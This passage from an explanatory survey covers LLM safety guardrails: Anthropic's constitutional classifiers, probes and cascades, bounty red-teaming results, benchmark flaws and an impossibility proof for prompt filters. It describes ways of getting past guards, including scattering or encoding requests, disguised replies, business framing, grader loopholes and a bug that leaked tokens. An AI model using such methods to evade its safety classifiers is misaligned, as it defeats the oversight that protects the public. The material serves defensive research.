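The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, with the unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the guarded one. This is about a 36,000-fold reduction, and the researchers' simulation gives a median closer to 100,000-fold. The size of the reduction depends on the number of steps, and for a process with five steps, the same guardrail would cut the chance of success less than threefold. Sharma and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent and does not account for a novice asking again after a failure.

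### Making training data from a constitution

The 2025 system starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. Anthropic uses this list to generate training examples, so the finished classifiers can run without it, whereas a judging model would receive such a list with every message.

The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The list of permitted subjects is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, school laboratory work and the uses of common medicines, as well as phishing scams and fake identity cards, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons. The classifiers are meant to let requests about those harmful subjects through and leave them to Claude's own safety training. Sharma and colleagues consider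 the permitted list essential for limiting wrong refusals.

Anthropic turns the constitution into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, meaning one without the usual training to refuse, writes questions for every category and then both harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software and language models vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
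3. The helpful-only model receives descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, including some that unfold over several messages.
4. Anthropic adds harmless questions written by contractors. It does not use customers' conversations for this.

OpenAI's moderation team had to search hundreds of thousands of real messages for a handful of rare harms. Anthropic can generate as many examples as it wants, and if the constitution changes, it can generate a new set without hand-labelling messages. But the classifiers learn from attacks generated by a language model, which may differ from the ones people try. More examples, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers all made the system harder to defeat.

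Sharma and colleagues also tested prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each message, with and without written reasoning or worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any of these prompted judges.

### One classifier for the prompt and one for the reply

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before Claude answers. It learns to block requests for forbidden information and prompts that try to set up a code with the model. The output classifier reads only the reply, so it could not interpret a code defined in the prompt.

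After every token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic labels only the whole reply and trains the classifier to predict that label from each partial reply, whereas the Qwen team trained its streaming guard with labels that marked where the harm began.

This leaves a choice about which score to train. The classifier could learn from its score at each token separately, which keeps training stable. But a system that stops a reply cannot later take the decision back, so in use only the highest score so far matters. Anthropic therefore blends the two:

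p(t) = (1 − ω) × score at token t + ω × highest score up to token t

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A streaming classifier can correctly identify a harmful reply but stop it too late. To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked reply at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the text before the cut was already harmful.

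### Attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic

For its main human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. Each had to find one method that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden CBRN questions. Another model graded the answers, counting those that contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answers.

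None of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports combined.

Many of the better scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got Claude to write such long answers that a few relevant details were bound to appear. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

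Anthropic usually summarises the effort as more than 3,000 hours. The researchers estimated the time from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports, which they acknowledge may have inflated the estimate. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The test shows that classifiers can hold off a large group of paid attackers for two months, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That false positive rate is far too high for a commercial product.

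### The version meant for customers

Anthropic then built a second version with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons, and it refused over 95% of the attacks in Anthropic's automated test. Some of those attacks used methods absent from the training data, and no single method worked on all ten questions. But nobody had adjusted the attacks in response to this system's answers, as a human attacker would.

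In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration system about chemical weapons to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

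The demonstration was easier to defeat than a real product for two reasons. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on any successful attack.

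The classifiers increased the cost of running Claude by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from reading prompts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens.

### Is 0.38% a rate or an increase?

The best-known figure for the 2025 system's effect on ordinary users is 0.38%, which Anthropic describes differently across its publications. In the original paper, it is an increase in the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues ran the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, and Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with the classifiers. That is 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted in its announcement that the difference was not statistically significant.

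Cunningham and colleagues later describe the same number as a refusal rate and compare it with their new system's 0.05%. In its summary of the redesign, Anthropic calls the number an increase but makes the same comparison and reports an 87% drop. The two measures differ because the classifiers' refusal rate includes conversations that Claude would have refused anyway, while an increase excludes them.

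A better comparison comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who rebuilt the older design, with its separate input and output classifiers, and measured it on live traffic. It refused 0.073% of that traffic, and the new system reduced refusals by about a third from that rate.

The 0.38% figure also applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues trained the improved classifiers on the broader CBRN rules that the red-teamers had faced, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Refusals increased more for users who ask about chemistry than for other users.

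### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed a weakness in checking the prompt and the reply separately. Some attackers scattered a request across a long, innocent-looking prompt and had Claude put it back together. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

These methods also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

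To address this, the researchers used an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then rereads the conversation after each new batch of tokens in the reply, so it always judges the reply together with the user's request. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the request to disguise it. The researchers did not need a new training method because their existing input classifier worked well in this role.

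The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model processed the replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute first with a cascade and then with a linear probe.

### A probe that reuses the model's own computation

A linear probe turns the guarded model's activations, which the model would otherwise discard after use, into a single score. If ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

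p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b).

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight in W, adds up the results and adds a constant b to get the logit. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. Training determines the values of W and b.

A probe this simple makes two kinds of mistake when it scores a reply token by token, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to address both.

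**Logit smoothing** prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless reply. The probe averages its logits over the last 16 tokens. If 15 of them have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is (15 × −4 + 12) / 16 = −3. This gives a probability of about 0.05, so the reply continues, whereas the one token on its own would give a probability of almost 1. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

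**The softmax-weighted loss** deals with replies that start harmlessly. Two replies may begin with the same polite introduction, after which one turns dangerous. The training label applies to the whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would tell the probe that the same introduction is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position t a weight:

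w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z(s) / τ)

Here z(t) is the smoothed logit, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is a setting that the researchers fixed at 1. For three positions with logits of −4, −4 and 2, the weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995, so only the last position has much effect on training. If the exchange is harmful, scoring the introduction as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a mistake and receives nearly the full penalty.

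The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This was nearly as good as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using fewer layers or leaving out either change to the training made the probe worse.

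Its great advantage is cost. For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Some options fall between these two extremes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to detect requests about biological weapons. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that would have added 25% to the cost of running the model. Their simplest probe, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried.

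### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better second stage that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm only triggers a second check and the user never notices. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sits behind small classifiers for the same reason.

If the first stage costs C₁ per exchange, the second costs C₂, and a fraction f of the traffic goes on to the second, then the average cost is

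C = C₁ + f × C₂.

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two models and no probe. The first model was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first model accounts for 77% of this, so the way to reduce compute was to replace that model, since making the second more efficient would have saved little.

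In the final system, a linear probe does the first check using almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Counting the probe's compute as zero, the total is about 0.055, or one eighteenth, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. This is about one eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

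The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On the red-teaming exchanges, this combination stopped more attacks than either part alone or a pair of separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one can often correct the other. The researchers tuned the weights for these comparisons on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which somewhat inflates the combinations' results. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, though, equal weights did nearly as well.

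Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. The system therefore allows more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flags. As with Safety Reasoner, the second stage never examines exchanges that the first stage clears. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* warns that an attacker who can reliably fool the first stage has defeated the whole cascade, however good the second stage is.

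### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs in turn. Each attacker tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures are relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

| System | Guarded model | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
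|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Only one person found a high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Testers had found four such methods against the oldest design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

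The large saving in compute is believable because it follows from the arithmetic of the cascade. Part of the saving, however, comes from a newer second-stage model and faster software, which would have cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third even without a first stage.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. The final system refused less often than the oldest design but about 40% more often than the cascade it replaced. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% refusal rate as covering harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all traffic.

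The robustness figures rest on very few vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they turned up independently, that many attempts would still produce one or none about an eighth of the time. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, and one or none would turn up about half the time. The results suggest that the final system is more robust than the oldest one, but they can't show that it is more robust than the cascade. Matching the cascade with an eighth of the computation would still be a considerable achievement.

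The four tests also differed in ways that could have affected the counts. The guarded model changed, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter far more than the model they guard. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Better-informed attackers probably made the later tests harder for the guardrail. The new questions could have made them harder or easier.

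### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind has independently tested probes for a different risk. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This domain is harder in one respect, because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a judge.

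| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Automated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe fails because a request of a few dozen tokens barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands. Taking the highest running average fixes this, but gives a very long harmless prompt many more chances to produce one high score. The probe Google selected learns which tokens to give more weight, averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

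Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but it is trained differently and uses activations from every layer. Cunningham and colleagues cut off the conversations in their probe experiments at 20,000 tokens, so those experiments don't show how the probe would perform on prompts as long as Google's. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, the running average did much better than the plain one, for the reason Google's results also suggest. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites other research in which probes were sensitive to changes in length.

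Google's findings on cascades support Anthropic's. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds instead of one. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and passes only the inputs with scores in between to Gemini. It had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

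Neither company's probes come close to stopping every attack. Google's selected probe missed more than 40% of the jailbreaks that another model wrote for the test, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic argues in its summary that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its activations. Google's figures are a reason to be cautious about that claim, at least for probes that read only the prompt.

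### Attackers outside the bounty programme

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and it designed the classifiers, recruited most of the attackers, wrote the questions and set the standard for success. To its credit, its researchers published the failures as well as the successes. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts, but the researchers disclosed in an important footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

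Cunningham and colleagues present the two-stage cascade as their production-grade defence in an abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so it was not an experimental version that Anthropic had already abandoned. A bounty programme measures what participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a government or a well-funded group could spend much more.

The final system's record of no universal jailbreaks also comes from a bounty programme, in which it faced about a third as many attempts as the cascade did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic still maintained in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its later model Claude Mythos.

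## Do test scores predict what a guard catches in use?

Few developers put their guards through a bounty programme. Most test them on public collections of labelled prompts and publish the scores, as Mistral did with Shieldstral. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* treats high scores on its three main test sets as evidence that its guard, ARBITER, can detect jailbreaks, because those sets contain jailbreaks. ARBITER's developers also tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection they had not used to train it. Public tests are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they use the same prompts for every guard.

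Critics think a high score may show little more than that a guard recognizes published prompts. Developers often train and test guards on prompts from the same public collections, while an attacker can write new ones. Whether the critics are right matters to people choosing a guard to download, who may have only the scores to go on.

A test's mix of harmful and harmless prompts can also inflate a guard's score. On WildJailbreak, where roughly nine in ten prompts are harmful, a rival guard called AprielGuard has an F1 of 96% despite wrongly flagging 31% of the harmless prompts.

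### Nine guards against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues compared nine guards on security, efficiency and their effect on harmless requests. Some guards ran in two versions, one reading only the prompt and one also reading the reply. The researchers placed each guard around Meta's Llama 3 8B and launched nine kinds of attack, from jailbreaks shared online to automated attacks that adapt over several messages. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

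The table gives results for some of the guards. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta. GradientCuff measures how sensitive the guarded model's refusal is to changes in the prompt, so it needs access to the model's internals. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the replies.

| Guard | Attacks the guard let through, average | Attacks that succeeded, average | Adaptive multi-message attacks that succeeded |
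|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 70.4% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% | 85% |
| GradientCuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 64% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 28.0% | 13.5% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt and reply | 14.1% | 14.1% | 95% |

The first two columns of figures differ because Llama 3 often refused attacks that the guard missed. Llama Guard let through 70% of attacks when it read only the prompt, and adding it lowered the success rate by just one percentage point. If a developer publishes only the success rate, the guard gets credit for the model's own refusals. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Vicuna, an open model with weaker safety training, far more attacks succeeded and some guards became much less effective. A guard's results with one model may therefore not hold with another.

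The last column gives the strongest reason to doubt fixed test sets. GuardReasoner cut the success rate of a fixed set of multi-message attacks from 22.7% to 10.7% when it read both prompt and reply, but it made no useful difference against attacks that adapted as they went.

Better protection usually took more time or memory. Attacks succeeded least often against the prompt-only version of GuardReasoner, but it was among the slowest guards and used the most memory. WildGuard flagged fewer harmless prompts when it could also read the model's reply, but it then had to wait for the model to finish.

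Wang and colleagues also averaged five measures into an overall ranking. Prompt Guard let through about 60% of attacks but still came first because it was fast, needed almost no memory and rarely flagged harmless prompts. An operator worried about weapons would weight the measures differently. The researchers conclude that no guard did best on everything.

### Published prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Every model with published figures was less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the published prompts and the largest drop.

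These figures overstate the problem for some guards. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on a set that is almost entirely harmful, even if it is no worse at spotting harm. Young's totals make it possible to estimate how many of the harmful prompts each guard caught:

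| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

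The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If a guard got all ten wrong, its figure in the last column would rise by about seven points. Llama Guard's drop shrinks from 26 points to about three, which is too small to be meaningful with so few new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop remains very large.

Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. Many of the new prompts also differ from the published ones by presenting a request as ordinary business or research. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A guard trained to recognise violence, hate and weapons might classify that request as safe even if it had never been trained on a public test. On the 28 prompts with a business framing, the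 guards were wrong 97% of the time. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to be difficult, so they don't show how often a guard would fail on typical attacks.

The study also found that IBM's smaller guard and one from NVIDIA sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that may not show up in a test score. An automated check found this in 11.1% of the IBM guard's responses and 13.6% of the NVIDIA guard's. A system that acted only on a clear verdict and ignored the rest of the text would not pass these answers on to the user, but it would still need a rule for responses without a verdict.

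### Recognising where a prompt came from

*When Benchmarks Lie* suggests why guards do worse on unfamiliar prompts. It describes linear probes trained on 18 collections totaling 105,000 prompts. In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same collections. The alternative is to train on all but one collection and test on the one left out, repeating this for each collection.

The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes on one Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole collections left out, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

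The probes seem to have partly learned which collection a prompt came from. Several collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by labeling a prompt harmless whenever it was laid out like an email from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose messages researchers often use. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

To find such shortcuts, the study compared the weight *w* of each feature in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each collection *i*:

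r = min over i of (w without collection i) / w

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, but only 0.2 when the Enron emails are left out. Its *r* is at most 0.1, so it depends heavily on those emails. A feature that detects many kinds of attack should have an *r* close to 1. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, and standard methods for making a classifier generalise did not close the performance gap.

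Still, an AUC of 0.912 is far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probes had also learned something that carried over to collections left out of training. But a left-out collection is an easier test than an attacker who studies the guard.

An average score can hide a guard's complete failure on one kind of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a small classifier on three families of attack that were not in its training data. The classifier caught all 60 prompts with added strings of noise and all 100 prompts in a common encoding, after a program had decoded them. It caught none of the 60 prompts that broke a request into parts. Most of those scored around 0.02, so the classifier would have missed them even if its threshold had been lowered from 0.25 to 0.03.

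A detector may score badly because it was built for a different task from the one being tested. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injection, while the harmful prompts in the second test come from a public collection of requests for harmful content. The same detector also caught no plainly harmful requests in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Memorisation may have raised the first score, but this mismatch could explain the zero.

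### How long experts need

Attackers can change their approach after each failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. For certain kinds of harmful request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

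In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports that the time needed to defeat some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. In one comparison, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat, as general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

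In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The subject and probably the model were different from those in the earlier figures, so this result does not show that progress had stalled at several hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did defeat Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

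These tests are closer to real misuse than a benchmark is, but they measure the whole system. A model that takes seven hours to defeat may have a good guard, strong safety training or both. The time also depends on the attackers' skill and tools. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 might defeat a system with much less human work than earlier figures suggest.

The most direct test of whether benchmarks predict protection would be to compare guards' scores with how long experts take to defeat those guards. The published times aren't enough to answer this question because they describe companies' complete systems, while benchmarks often score a guard on its own.

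### Checking a whole region at once

Red-teaming covers only the attacks that people try. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a mathematical guarantee that a classifier would flag everything in a region around known harmful examples. They trained three toxicity classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

A region of similar sentences is hard to define because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The researchers therefore worked with the activations in each classifier's last layer, just before it calculates a score. They drew a box around the activations for 10,000 toxic examples, rotated to fit as closely as possible. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of examples.

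Like a linear probe, the classifier bases its score on a weighted total of the activations plus a constant *b*. If activation *i* lies between *l* and *u* within the box, the lowest possible total is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score for the lowest total in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose two activations have weights of 2 and −1, the constant is 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If the first activation lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Its score is 0.73, so the classifier flags every point. If the second activation can be as high as 4, the lowest total is −2 and its score is 0.12, so the classifier misses at least one point.

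Every box failed for all three classifiers. This alone doesn't prove that a real message can get through, because the worst corner of a box may not correspond to any sentence, and the researchers could not turn these points back into text. However, each classifier also gave some of the original toxic examples scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below its threshold.

Those misses show that the gaps are real, but they also make the proof less informative. The single box contains every example, so one low-scoring example is enough to make the guarantee fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 examples would have revealed the same gap. The method would be more valuable if a classifier passed, because the guarantee would then cover every point in the box, including ones that no test had reached.

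A perfect score on a small test can also mean little. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic examples in an earlier test, but its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 300 in every 10,000 toxic examples.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted a statistical distribution to the toxic examples' activations and calculated what share of it lay above each classifier's usual threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. GPT-2 came first even though it had the lowest AUC of the three in the ordinary test. The researchers had to use a cruder approximation for Llama, so the reversal may come from the method rather than the classifiers.

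None of these figures applies directly to a commercial guard. The researchers tested only their own classifiers, and only on toxicity. The box covers only the kinds of harm in its examples. They checked only the last step of each classifier, so the results don't show how the earlier layers would represent a new attack. Repeating the calculation for a commercial guard would also require its weights, which its developer may keep secret.

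### When the model can decode what the guard cannot

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on guards that read only the prompt. They make four main assumptions:

- The guard runs much faster than the guarded model.
- It can try prompts on the model during training, but it cannot use the model's weights or internal workings when it judges a message.
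- It must let through nearly all prompts from some harmless source that produces many different ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a predictable, much longer time to solve.

One such puzzle gives a number *r* and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the answer is 16. Finding it takes ten squarings unless you know that 77 is 7 × 11. In that case, you can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are enormous, nobody knows a practical way to find them from *n*, and extra computers do not speed up the squaring because each step needs the previous result.

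The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request from the guard:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle, using the shortcut to learn its answer, and encrypts a harmful request with that answer as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker gives it the disguised digits instead, and it produces a prompt that looks like any other.
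3. The guarded model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The guard may also recover the digits, but it has no time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell them from random ones. If it lets harmless prompts through, it must let this prompt through as well.

A fast guard that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would break the puzzle, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

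According to the theorem, there is a model for which every such guard fails. Ball and colleagues built that model to decode hidden requests. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. In a much milder and already familiar version of the problem, a guard without a decoder might miss encoded requests that the guarded model can read. *Reflex-Guard* could catch the encoded prompts in its test because its developers had added a decoder.

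The proof does not rule out a guard that reads the reply, which may recognise a harmful answer if the model gives it in plain words. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about replies that applies even to a guard with more computing power than the model, but in that theorem, whether a reply is harmful depends on a puzzle hidden inside it. They acknowledge that filtering replies is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is more relevant to replies whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that leads a company to exclude certain customers.

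The proof also does not cover linear probes, because they read the guarded model's activations. If the model has decoded a request, its activations may contain some trace of the decoded content, but the theorem does not show that a probe would find it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. This supports research on probes but does not show that current probes are good enough.

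### What each kind of evidence can support

Benchmarks are most useful for comparisons where little else changes, such as checking whether an update has made a guard worse at catching known attacks. A claim about new attacks needs test prompts from a source the developers did not use in training. The results should also give separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts, because otherwise a change in the mix of prompts can look like a change in the guard.

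If an expert red-teamer defeats a system in six hours, the system has a gap, and someone with similar skills and tools could find one in about that time. If nobody succeeds, as in some of Anthropic's bounty programmes, the value of the result depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were.

A proof applies to every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Ball and colleagues' theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a fast prompt filter that can protect every possible model. But it gives no failure rate for a particular guard, so a company cannot use it to choose between two products.

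Live traffic can reveal failures that none of these methods anticipated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 examples. Between April and June, monitoring found threats getting past it, and the researchers selected six kinds for further work. Three were unfamiliar ways of phrasing a request, including rewriting it in classical Chinese. The other three were subjects the guard had not learned to block, such as help with gambling.

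## How many harmless requests should be blocked?

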